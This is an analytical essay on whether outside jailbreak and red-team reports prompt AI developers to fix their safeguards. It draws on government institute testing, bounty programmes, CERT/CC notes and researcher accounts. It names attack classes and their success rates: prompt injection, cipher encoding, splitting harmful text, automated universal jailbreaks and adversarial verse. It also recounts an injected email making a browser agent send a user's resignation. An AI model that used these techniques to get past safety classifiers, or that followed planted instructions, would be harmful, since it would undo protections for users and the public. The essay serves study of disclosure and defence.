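The study also leaves users exposed to known weaknesses for 90 days. Coordinated disclosure often sets a deadline at least that long, but the company knows about the weakness during that time and can work on it. The researchers could reduce the harm by holding back only minor jailbreaks and reporting dangerous ones at once. They would then learn how companies respond to minor reports, but companies may respond differently to the serious ones that funders care about most.

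## Developers' acknowledgments of outside testers

Developers already know much of what such a study would try to estimate, including when a report arrived, who read it and what staff changed afterwards. They rarely publish any of it, but on 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described changes they had made after tests by the government institutes CAISI, in the US, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), in the UK.

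### What OpenAI fixed

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. In one, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. It reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

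The fix came so soon after CAISI's report that coincidence is very unlikely. Together with OpenAI's own statement, this timing leaves little doubt that the report caused the fix to happen when it did.

It is less clear how long the flaws would have lasted without CAISI's report. CAISI's staff first thought attackers could not use the flaws because of the product's other protections. They changed their minds after finding a way to combine the flaws with an attack on the AI model itself, which worked about half the time. An OpenAI tester who found the same flaws might also have dismissed them. OpenAI calls the flaws "novel" but does not say whether anyone at the company had seen them before. The flaws also endangered users rather than getting the model to help with something harmful, so the case shows how OpenAI handled an outside security report, not how it handles jailbreaks.

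AISI's project did concern jailbreaks. From May 2025 its staff attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards in response, and AISI attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI says some led to product changes, some to corrections in how it enforced its policies, and some to further training of its classifiers. For example, AISI found settings that let harmful material pass in or out of the product without triggering moderation, and OpenAI changed them. OpenAI also used a set of AISI's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitoring and to measure the improvement.

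OpenAI says only "some", not how many reports led to each kind of change or whether any led to nothing, so nobody can calculate a rate of fixes from its account. VentureBeat, describing OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent, reports more specifically that AISI found seven universal attacks and OpenAI patched them before launch. But the article elsewhere credits seven universal exploits to a group of testers with doctorates, so it is weak evidence for who found them.

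OpenAI also mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing the safeguards in three other campaigns, which included internal and external work. AISI may therefore have reported some weaknesses that other testers had found or were about to find.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is more useful for attribution because it matches specific weaknesses to Anthropic's response to each. Both institutes tested several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, before and after Anthropic deployed them.

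| What the government testers found | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions that misled early classifiers, a technique called prompt injection | Patched the weaknesses |
| A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges to escape detection | Restructured the safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness |
| Requests disguised with ciphers and substituted characters | Improved detection of disguised content |
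| Universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's defences, such as splitting harmful text into harmless-looking pieces | Made targeted improvements to its filters |
| An automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was using the result to improve its safeguards |

The restructuring is the most important of these changes. Anthropic wrote that it did this "rather than simply patching this individual exploit", which suggests that the testers prompted a broader fix.

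Anthropic's acknowledgment of government testers may also help to show who exposed the two weaknesses behind the January 2026 redesign, a question its research papers left open. The redesign introduced a classifier that reads each answer together with the request, because the older system had judged answers in isolation. Four months earlier, Anthropic had credited the testers with finding both kinds of attack, those that split up harmful requests to hide them and those that disguised the answers.

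If the restructuring and the new classifier are the same change, outsiders helped prompt a redesign that cut the rate of serious jailbreaks by about half, although that estimate is based on only 15 jailbreaks. The dates fit, and the January paper thanks both institutes. But Anthropic did not describe the new structure in September, and participants in its bounty programme had tried similar techniques, so the link is likely but not certain.

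A later paper by Anthropic staff gives some idea of how well the changes worked. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on three Claude models that Anthropic protects with classifiers. Most of the jailbreaks rarely got past the latest classifier. Some complex ciphers still got past in 52% to 92% of attempts, although Anthropic had said in 2025 that its improved detection could block disguised content "regardless of encoding method". A prompt-injection jailbreak from one of the government institutes got past 84% of the time on two of the models.

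These rates may be too high, because Zhu and colleagues counted every exchange that the classifier did not block, which could include exchanges where the model refused or misunderstood the disguised request. Even so, the rates are hard to reconcile with "regardless of encoding method". Anthropic may have been right about who prompted the change but too optimistic about its effect.

### Why an admission is good evidence

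When a company thanks outsiders for helping to repair its defences, it admits that they beat those defences and gives up credit it could have kept for its own engineers. Anthropic's statements are also specific, and the two institutes would know if they were false.

The earlier worked example gave "outside" a prior of 0.30, "internal" 0.50 and "parallel" 0.20. Suppose the probability that a company would publicly credit testers with prompting a particular fix is 0.5 if their report made the difference, 0.05 if general hardening produced the fix, and 0.15 if staff found the same weakness themselves. Such a credit alone then raises "outside" to about 0.73, higher than the quick fix and the citation together raised it.

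A company's motives could make those likelihoods wrong. Crediting outside testers carries little risk once the weakness is fixed, and Anthropic reported that it had finished responding to four of the five weaknesses in the table. OpenAI presented its work with the institutes as a way to increase the adoption of AI and build trust in its systems. Both companies also have an interest in good relations with the US and UK governments.

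AISI has its own reason to be generous, because it tests the models under voluntary arrangements that a company can end. On the day of the two posts, it published *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, which praised the access that both companies had given and directed readers to their accounts. The timing shows that the three organisations coordinated, so their statements should not count as three independent sources. Davies, whose AISI team did much of the testing, credited recent progress mostly to the companies' investment. Each side has praised the other, and that praise could be accurate or just polite.

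If a company eager to please a partner has a 0.4 probability of crediting that partner even when staff had found the weakness themselves, the probability of "outside" rises only to about 0.59, and that of "parallel" rises from 0.20 to about 0.31. The statement still nearly rules out general hardening alone as the source of the fix, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody inside the company had found the weakness.

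Admissions of continuing failure are more convincing. Zhu and colleagues gained little for their employer by reporting that several outside jailbreaks still worked.

### What the companies already knew

Neither company said in September 2025 which of the weaknesses its own staff had already found. Anthropic's staff had trained a classifier against coded communication by January 2025, so the government testers did not introduce the company to the problem of ciphers, though they may have found ciphers that the classifier missed.

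Anthropic also gave the testers a list of "documented vulnerabilities" to help them focus on promising areas, so some of their findings may have built on weaknesses that Anthropic's staff had already recorded. The company presumably still has the list, and if it published the date of each entry, or just marked which of the five findings in the table were on it, outsiders could see what the testers had added.

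The testers received other help besides the list. OpenAI showed AISI prototypes of its safeguards, gave it models without some of their guardrails, and let it read the company's internal policy on biological misuse. OpenAI also let AISI switch off some protections to test others separately, and stopped banning its accounts. Anthropic gave government testers live access to its classifiers' scores, which showed how close each attempt came to succeeding, and kept in daily contact with them at critical times.

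This access let the institutes find some weaknesses that an academic working with the public product could not have found. That makes their contribution harder to replace, but it also makes the posts poor evidence about the value of academic jailbreak papers. The access may also reduce the value of each fix. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures AISI found would be much harder for a malicious user to discover, so blocking them early may have stopped few real attacks.

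Testers without such partnerships can expect less. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that even FAR.AI, which has close contacts at several developers, has no guarantee that a developer will act on a finding.

Public credit does not always go to the people who contribute most. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks, all from outside Anthropic's staff. Their appendix lists 15 from Anthropic's bounty programme, six from the government institutes, six from academic papers and one from the jailbreaker Pliny. They thank the two institutes by name but label the bounty submissions only "bug bounty". Some bounty participants may prefer to be anonymous, and their agreements with Anthropic may limit what either side can reveal. Still, a reader who counted thanks would conclude that the institutes had supplied most of the attacks, and one who counted citations would credit the academics, whom the paper cites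 but does not thank.

### From an outside attack to an Anthropic employee

Anthropic and OpenAI credited institutions in their posts but did not name the staff who acted on the findings. For one later attack, the acknowledgments in two papers point to a particular person.

In February 2026, Davies, Giglemiani and four colleagues, all at AISI, published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, which presents their automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks. The method succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers and the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. They write that they told both companies at least six weeks before publication, and that both had replicated the attack with AISI and had "active mitigation efforts".

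The acknowledgments in the paper on the AISI attack thank Zihan Wang for replicating the work and exploring defences, but do not give Wang's employer. A May 2026 paper by Zhu and colleagues, all at Anthropic, lists Zihan Wang as an author who implemented the same attack and ran it against Anthropic's deployed safeguards.

The Wang whom Davies and colleagues thank is almost certainly the Anthropic researcher Zihan Wang, third author of the company's January 2026 paper on its improved classifiers, though neither paper makes the connection explicitly. The name alone would not prove this, particularly since OpenAI had also replicated the attack. But Davies and colleagues separately thank Anthropic for sharing early findings about defences, which matches the work they thank Wang for. Two different Wangs would both have had to work on replicating the same new attack within a few months of each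 other.

AISI's finding reached someone who worked on the relevant safeguard before it became public, so the claim that it influenced any defence Anthropic built afterwards passes the hoop test. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, AISI's blog post about the same work, reports that a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with AISI's help. The post does not name the researcher, who may have been Wang or someone at OpenAI.

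According to footnotes in the paper, Anthropic confirmed that it knew of no fully automated attack before this one that had beaten its classifiers under the same conditions. OpenAI confirmed that it knew of no earlier automated attack that had beaten GPT-5's classifier without a human-written jailbreak to start from. These statements are some evidence against parallel discovery, because a company whose own testers had built the same attack would have had no reason to confirm either claim.

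The acknowledgments do not completely rule out that the change would have happened without Davies and colleagues' work. Anthropic's staff could have been developing a similar attack that did not yet work. Davies and colleagues thought that sophisticated attackers were probably already exploring similar approaches, so another outsider might have reported one later. Anthropic also had some warning, since it wrote in September 2025 that government testers had built a system for refining jailbreaks automatically. That warning came from outsiders too, which strengthens the case for crediting outside research as a whole.

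The evidence that staff worked on the problem is much stronger than the evidence that their work made users safer. The AISI paper describes the response as "active mitigation efforts". The blog post goes further and says that both companies had developed measures specifically against the attack. Neither describes the measures, so nobody outside can check them.

Three months after the paper, Zhu and colleagues found that the attack still got past Anthropic's latest classifier in 92% to 100% of attempts. Anthropic may nevertheless have built a useful defence against people developing the attack, which takes hundreds of thousands of requests, many of which the classifiers flag. AISI had recommended looking for suspicious patterns across requests instead of relying on better judgments about each one. Zhu and colleagues tested the classifier on individual exchanges, so their result is little evidence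 of whether Anthropic would detect and ban an ordinary customer who tried to develop the attack.

### When a tester loses access

AISI could help change safeguards before launch only because the companies gave it access to their models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI to test. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that similar US organisations did get access. It was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

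The reason is disputed. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, according to a Bloomberg story in NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes it to a request from Washington. That would fit with Kelly's (2026) report, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, that later in the month the White House asked both companies to keep the models they launched on 22 September from AISI until US officials had tested them. A US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. But AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, so the policy did not always keep AISI out.

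The interruption was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US government had withdrawn its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test models before release. Asked how long this would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

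Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that AISI can still find problems after a launch, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before anyone uses them. AISI therefore cannot have prompted changes to Mythos 5.1 through pre-release tests of that model. If Anthropic thanks AISI less often for its 2026 models than for its 2025 models, the most likely reason is that AISI had less access, rather than that its testers had less to contribute. Access also affects what both sides are willing to publish, since testers who were once shut out may be more careful about criticising the company that lets them back in.

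In principle, the gap allows a comparison that developers would never arrange themselves. If AISI's testing makes a large difference, outsiders should find more serious jailbreaks after launch in the models AISI missed than in those it tested. Mythos 5.1 is poorly suited to this comparison because only selected US organisations can use it and Anthropic relaxed its safeguards for them. The 22 September models might work better, if AISI did miss them. But US officials were due to test those models, and Anthropic's classifiers already included the changes that AISI had helped to prompt in 2025. The comparison could therefore measure only what AISI's latest round of testing would have added.

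## What outside researchers report

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about testers they had chosen and given special access. Most people who find jailbreaks have no such arrangement. Companies seldom publish anything about the reports these people send, so the main evidence on what happened to the reports comes from the people who sent them.

### Reports that met silence

In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety non-profit MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He used the address xAI gives for reporting such problems and attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that he received only an automated reply.

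Barton-Cooper kept testing, so his case is more informative than most. He had found the jailbreak that September, and in the following weeks Grok 4 was among the models it worked on most reliably. When he tried it with 179 harmful requests in 2026, Grok 4 gave fully harmful answers to about 11% of them, and the newer Grok 4.5 gave one such answer in two runs. xAI had apparently strengthened the safeguards on a model it had already released, so an automated reply did not mean the company was doing nothing.

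Barton-Cooper thinks xAI may have acted on his report, but he has no confirmation. He noticed that a biological-risk flag had started to appear in Grok's visible reasoning just before it refused. A new biology safeguard, added independently of his report, could explain those refusals. xAI's staff could also have learned from a similar prompt that Pliny had posted publicly.

General hardening explains this result less well. Grok 4.5 resisted Barton-Cooper's prompt almost completely, but FAR.AI found that 385 of its 500 expert combinations were universal jailbreaks on the same model. That looks more like a response to his prompt, or to something close to it. The comparison is loose, though, because the two tests used different requests and Barton-Cooper counted only answers that got the highest possible score.

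In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, the Italian team of Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested whether 25 models would answer harmful requests written as verse. Hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time, and requests converted to verse automatically succeeded about 43% of the time. Before publishing, the team warned all the companies that made the models and offered them the full data. By 1 December, according to Euronews (2025), only Anthropic had replied, saying it was reviewing the study.

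eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* gives the same account and attributes it to Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers. The two articles should therefore count as one person's testimony. They also describe only the first weeks. A company that replied in January, or trained its next model on the poems without replying to anyone, would look the same in both articles as a company that deleted the email.

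Michael Fire and Lior Rokach of Ben-Gurion University in Israel also warned the developers of leading models about a universal jailbreak. They called the responses "underwhelming", Futurism reports. Some developers did not answer, and others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bounty programmes. Fire and Rokach could not tell from the latter replies whether anyone had also forwarded the report to the engineers.

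How much a researcher can infer from a company's silence depends on how it responds to other researchers' reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company acts on 30% of the reports it receives. It sends only an automated reply to half of the reports it acts on and to 95% of the rest. A researcher who hears nothing more should then lower the probability that the company acted on her report from 30% to about 18%. If the company never sends anyone more than an automated reply, the probability stays at 30%.

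### Reports that met disagreement

Developers do respond to FAR.AI. Gleave says that they listen but dispute how severe a finding is, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and make no guarantees.

A dispute like this can be better evidence for attribution than a polite thank-you. It shows that somebody read the report, which researchers usually have to assume, and it may also show what the company was planning. One developer told FAR.AI that a fix was not on its roadmap. If it had made the fix a month later, that answer would have been strong evidence that staff were not already working on the problem. Keeping rejections can therefore help researchers who want credit for a fix.

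Sometimes a company leaves a weakness open because closing it would also hurt legitimate users. In April 2026 the security company LayerX found a simple way to get Claude to attack a computer network. LayerX told Anthropic, but the weakness was still there weeks later, according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express reprinted in May. The newspaper noted that a fix might have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own defences. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Claude has many layers of protection and "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others".

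LayerX's chief executive, Or Eshed, predicted that attacks would eventually force AI companies to rethink their approach. If he is right, attacks may one day lead Anthropic to make the change that LayerX asked for. LayerX would then have been right about the weakness without having caused the fix, though its report could still have saved some time if Anthropic's engineers had kept and used it.

Google's more general reason for keeping jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme is that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If Google is right about its own models, its fixes will mostly arrive with new versions, months after a report. A researcher who retests after 90 days would then find the weakness still open and might wrongly conclude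 that Google had ignored her.

### Reports through an intermediary

David Kuszmar, a researcher who found a jailbreak in ChatGPT in November 2024, had trouble reaching anyone. Heise's *ChatGPT*, drawing on BleepingComputer's reporting, says that OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, the platform that runs its bounty programme, and that US authorities including the FBI showed no interest. A joint attempt with BleepingComputer's journalists also failed. SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics* says he turned to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) after he could not reach OpenAI directly.

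His difficulty was typical of the time. That February, Fortune (2025) described the field as still lacking an established way to report flaws in AI models.

CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) reports that CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024. By the time CERT/CC published, 45 days later on 30 January 2025, OpenAI had "mitigated this vulnerability". With the monthly chances used earlier, 20% and 2%, the probability that OpenAI would have fixed the weakness unprompted in those 45 days is about 28% and 3%, respectively.

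The timing is thus only moderate evidence, and OpenAI's statement adds little to it. A spokesperson thanked Kuszmar for disclosing his findings and said that the company was constantly working to make its models more robust. OpenAI could have said this whether Kuszmar's report prompted the fix or a routine update happened to include it. CERT/CC's staff had reproduced the jailbreak and found that ChatGPT sometimes removed the prompt for violating its policies and then answered it anyway. One of OpenAI's safeguards was therefore already detecting the attack, and engineers who noticed this in their logs could have found the fault without Kuszmar.

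Three months later CERT/CC published a second note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025). Kuszmar and Jacob Liddle had each reported one of the jailbreaks, which worked on many companies' models with almost identical wording. The note is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of how developers respond, because one organisation sent the same findings to seven of them. This table shows what CERT/CC had recorded by the end of April 2025.

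| Developer | Notified | Days until publication | Statement recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Yes, dated 27 March |
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X (for Grok) | 8 April | 17 | None |

In the same note, however, CERT/CC reported that several of the companies had sent statements and changed their products to stop the jailbreaks. It did not name the companies. The only recorded statement is from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its system's architecture. DeepSeek promised to keep improving its security but did not announce a specific fix. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, although it also included DeepSeek in its list of affected services. Microsoft's Copilot is on that list too, but Microsoft has no entry of its own.

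The six companies with blank entries probably weren't all silent. CERT/CC's January note quotes OpenAI's spokesperson but also records that CERT/CC received no statement from OpenAI. Companies may have answered by email while nobody filled in the form. If so, some of them did change their products after CERT/CC's notice, and outside reports probably influenced at least one of those changes. But the note doesn't show which companies made changes, or when, so it doesn't support a claim about any one of them.

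CERT/CC could have made more use of the staggered notification dates. X learned of the jailbreaks 33 days after OpenAI did. If CERT/CC had retested every service each week, it could have checked whether the jailbreaks stopped working on OpenAI's models before they stopped working on X's. The evidence from seven companies and three notification dates would still have been thin, but CERT/CC could collect much more by running the same weekly tests for each new report.

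### How far to trust the witnesses

Outside researchers know what they reported and how the model behaved later, but they don't see the developer's internal decisions. In the model-stealing case, OpenAI's confirmation and the dates of the fixes supported the researchers' claim. Barton-Cooper has less evidence. He says that some developers have fixed the weakness he reported in 2025, while others have released new models that still have it. Without dates or confirmations from the companies that fixed it, his statement shows that the weakness disappeared from some products but not why.

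Researchers also gain from claiming influence. A grant application sounds better if the applicant's last paper made ChatGPT safer, and a security company can use a fix in its advertising. Readers therefore have reason to discount a researcher's claim that a fix would not have happened without her, particularly since she cannot know that. Her claims about dates and messages deserve more trust because the company has the same emails and could contradict her.

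Complaints of neglect need some discounting as well. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to set up better reporting channels, and accounts of ignored warnings support their case. Journalists also find an ignored warning more newsworthy than a routine repair. These motives don't make the accounts false, and Barton-Cooper's description of his email is specific enough that xAI could deny it if it were wrong. But readers are less likely to hear about the reports that companies handled well.

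Testimony is most convincing when it goes against the witness's interest. Davies praised the companies' investment even though his job is to attack their models. Barton-Cooper had reason to portray xAI as negligent, but he also published evidence that its models had improved and that his report might be the reason.

Researchers can strengthen their testimony by withholding part of a finding. In 2023 Zou and his co-authors published some of their adversarial suffixes and held others back, The New York Times (2023) reported. They wanted to limit misuse and hoped that companies would stop the specific attacks they had found. The unpublished suffixes could also have served as the variants in a retest, which would have been better evidence of the researchers' influence than their own opinion.

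### What contracts and lawyers keep out of the record

Many of the people who could best describe a successful report are not allowed to. Anthropic's bounty programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose any jailbreak "(even resolved ones)" without its consent. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". A participant whose report led OpenAI to retrain a classifier could not publish the report, the date she sent it or the company's answer. She may also be unable to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

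The contracts also affect who takes part. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, commenters on the technology forum Hacker News objected that the agreement silenced participants and gave them no recourse if OpenAI rejected a submission. One wrote that the subject was "very much within my areas of interest" but that signing was "a lot to ask". People put off by the terms may post their jailbreaks on X instead, where the date is public. Others hoard the jailbreaks they find so that companies won't block them, according to the New York Times article of May 2026.

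Bounty platforms sometimes publish a summary without the finder's name. 0DIN (2025), a bounty platform for AI flaws, credits "Anonymous" in its public entry on a low-severity weakness that affected six models from four companies. The entry lists 13 March 2025 as the disclosure date and 26 September as the publication date. An investigator can use these dates but can't ask the finder what the companies said.

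Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits might also explain some of the companies' silence. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting its models' risks because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". Answering a report about a chemical-weapons jailbreak would prove that the company knew about the weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's evidence is that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm from frontier AI, and later backed away from it. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that anyone at OpenAI or xAI left a report unanswered because of it.

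The legal incentive could also work the other way. A court might think worse of a company that received screenshots of weapons instructions and did nothing than of one that replied and fixed the problem. A cautious lawyer might therefore tell staff to fix the weakness without replying to the person who reported it. If that is common, outside research influences safeguards more often than the public evidence suggests. If lawyers instead discourage staff from reading reports, outside research really does have less influence, as the companies' silence suggests.

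Researchers also have legal worries. Looking for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies, and promises not to sue people who report ordinary security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. A finding kept secret for this reason has no influence on the safeguard, so its absence from the record does not distort an estimate of what outside reports achieve, although the secrecy does reduce what they could achieve.

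An invented example shows how these gaps affect an estimate. Outsiders send developers 100 reports in a year, 40 through bounty programmes whose non-disclosure agreements bar any public discussion and 60 by other routes. The bounty reports lead to 24 fixes and the others to 12, so 36% of reports actually lead to a fix. Developers make six of the 12 non-bounty fixes so quietly that the researchers never notice. Of the 54 non-bounty researchers who see no change, 14 complain in public and 40 move on to other work. An investigator who collects every public account finds six successes and 14 failures, a success rate of 30%.

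The 30% figure is close to the true share only by luck. If company staff had already known about nearly everything in the bounty reports, and those reports had prompted only two fixes, the true share would be 14%, but the investigator would still find 30%. If all 54 disappointed researchers had complained, she would find six successes in 60 reports, or 10%, which is below the true share in both cases. The public accounts therefore aren't enough to estimate, even roughly, how often outside reports lead to fixes.

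The number of known successes is easier to interpret. The investigator finds six, while the true number is 36 in the first case and 14 in the second. Secrecy can lower this count but not raise it, so if the six are genuine, outside research prompted at least six fixes. The hidden fixes are probably concentrated at OpenAI and Anthropic, because their bounties cover jailbreaks. An estimate based on public testimony therefore probably understates outside influence most at those two companies.

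Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearinghouse would supply the missing denominator by publishing how many jailbreaks people reported for each model, along with how severe they were and how long each took to fix. These figures would not show which fixes the company would have made anyway, so an investigator would still need a comparison group.

### Asking the people who made the change

Company staff know things that researchers can't observe, and economists have long used surveys to learn them. For *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation* (1991), the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed executives at 76 large American companies in seven manufacturing industries. He asked what share of the new products and processes their companies introduced between 1975 and 1985 would have been substantially delayed or never developed without academic research from the previous 15 years.

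About 11% of new products and 9% of new processes depended on academic research. It gave very substantial help with a further 8% of products and 6% of processes, but the companies could have developed these without it. The share of new products that depended on academic research was 27% in the drug industry and about 1% in oil.

Mansfield's question closely matches the second of the four claims described earlier, that a change would have come later without the outside work. He distinguished it from the weaker claim that the research had helped. Jailbreak researchers who say their work "led to" a fix often don't make this distinction. If the same were true of safeguards, a survey on whether outside research had been useful would produce a far higher figure than one on whether the fix would have come later without it.

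*Links and Impacts* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2002) used a 1994 survey of managers who ran research laboratories for American manufacturers. About a third reported that research from universities and government laboratories had suggested new projects, and about a third that it had helped complete existing ones. These results count against the common picture in which academics supply the idea and companies do the rest. They also suggest asking whether an outside jailbreak paper first alerted staff to a weakness or helped them finish a defence they had already started, as the published probe method may have done for Anthropic's newer classifiers.

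The managers rated publications, conferences, informal conversations and consulting as the most important ways public research reached them. Counting only references would miss the conversations and much of the consulting.

Both surveys share a weakness with other testimony of this kind, because respondents had to imagine what would have happened without the research. A manager may not remember where an idea came from, or may never have known. An engineer who fixes a jailbreak because a colleague mentioned it might honestly credit the colleague, who had read about it in a paper. Company staff also have the opposite bias from researchers, because they gain from crediting their own team. Neither survey covered AI safeguards, so an investigator shouldn't apply the 11% figure to jailbreak fixes. The gap between the drug and oil industries is reason to expect a different number for AI.

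A survey of safeguard staff could ask Mansfield's question about specific fixes rather than ask for a general estimate. The surveyor could draw 50 fixes at random from a company's internal log and ask the engineers responsible for each one how they first learned of the weakness and how much later they would have fixed it without outside work. Random selection matters because people remember dramatic cases, and a jailbreak that reached the newspapers is more likely to have come from outside. Engineers could answer about work they did weeks earlier, while Mansfield's executives had to look back over as much as a decade.

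The surveyor could also ask the outside researchers who reported those weaknesses the same questions. If an engineer and a researcher agree that the report came first and led to an earlier fix, their agreement is stronger evidence than either answer alone, because they have opposing incentives. If they disagree, the surveyor would know which log entries to check.

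## Internal red-teaming and parallel discovery

An engineer who answered such a survey might say that her team already knew about the weakness. Companies can give the same answer to any researcher who wants credit for a fix. The answer is sometimes true, because a developer's staff can attack a model before anyone else has access to it, but outsiders usually have only the company's word for this.

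Staff who "already knew" about an attack may have seen it work once, recorded it as a serious problem, or begun a fix. Only a fix that was coming anyway would have protected users without the outside report. An OpenAI employee who found the ChatGPT Agent flaws but dismissed them, as CAISI's testers did at first, would have known about them and left them unfixed.

### Weaknesses that developers publish

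The simplest proof that a company already knew about an attack is that it had published it. Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that relies on very long prompts, in 2024, so anyone who reported the basic attack to Anthropic in 2025 would have been describing something the company already knew. The finding also influenced a safeguard, since Sharma and colleagues gave it as one reason for building classifiers.

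The publication date of an internal find is only the latest date by which staff knew of the weakness. They may have known for months, so a researcher who privately reported the same attack just before the paper came out could not tell whether she was first. Companies also have little reason to describe a weakness they can't yet fix, so the number of published internal finds is a minimum for how many weaknesses staff have found.

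For OpenAI and Google, however, Anthropic's paper was outside research. If either company trained a model against the attack after reading about it, outside research caused that change, although no university or non-profit took part. A funder of academic work can't count such a case in favour of its grants. It is also poor evidence that safety researchers can do useful work outside frontier companies.

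### OpenAI's automated attacker

Developers more often mention internal discoveries without publishing the details. The best example concerns Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, whose AI agent can view pages, click and type for the user. Attackers can target the agent with prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or email. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking because it endangers the user.

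According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025), the company had recently updated Atlas's agent because of "a new class of prompt-injection attacks uncovered through our internal automated red teaming". OpenAI had trained a language model to act as the attacker, rewarding it when its attacks succeeded. The attacker could test an injection on a simulated copy of the agent and revise it several times before settling on a final version. In OpenAI's demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

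The account is plausible because the attacker had advantages that outsiders lack. It could read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users, and OpenAI could run it on a large scale. OpenAI has also credited outsiders when they prompted a fix, as it did with the government institutes three months earlier. Internal testing therefore probably prompted this update.

But OpenAI didn't describe the new class of attacks or say when it found them, and no outsider checked the claim. It did write that the attacker had produced strategies absent from its human red-teaming and from "external reports". That phrase leaves out anything outsiders had posted publicly without reporting it to OpenAI, and the attacker's strategies may not belong to the class that prompted the update.

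Outsiders were working on the same general problem. Fortune reported in October 2025 that several social media users had already shown prompt injections working on Atlas, and in December that Brave, which makes a rival browser, had published research warning that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable. Neither article shows that anyone outside had found the class of attacks OpenAI meant. The public warnings may still have made the work more urgent inside the company, although OpenAI says it had been building defences since long before the launch.

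### Records that could settle the question

Software companies sometimes keep records that would settle such a claim. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), a study of how often separate people find the same software flaw, describes several entries in the public bug tracker for Google's Chrome browser. Google found one flaw internally on 17 January 2015, 19 days before an outside group, the Zero Day Initiative, reported it on 5 February.

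A second entry is less convincing. Two outsiders reported a flaw on 21 and 28 March 2012, and on 4 April a member of the Chrome security team noted that Google had found it too. The note is probably honest, but it came after both reports and gives no earlier date for Google's discovery.

Companies keep no record of many flaws their own staff find. People at Cisco and Apple told Herr and colleagues that their companies might fix a flaw before release without writing it down. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that staff didn't know about a flaw.

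Organisations that issue identification numbers for software vulnerabilities usually reserve a number when they accept a report or confirm a flaw, and publish the details later. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) uses the time between the two to estimate how long a company knew about a flaw before the public did. AI developers could reserve numbers for jailbreaks in the same way. The reservation dates would not always show when a developer found a jailbreak, because a company that finds a flaw itself may reserve the number only when the fix is ready.

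A developer that wants to keep its findings secret could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal the text. If an outsider later reported the same weakness, the developer could release its original note, and anyone could check that the note matched the code. But a developer could fingerprint hundreds of vague notes and release only those that happened to match an outsider's report.

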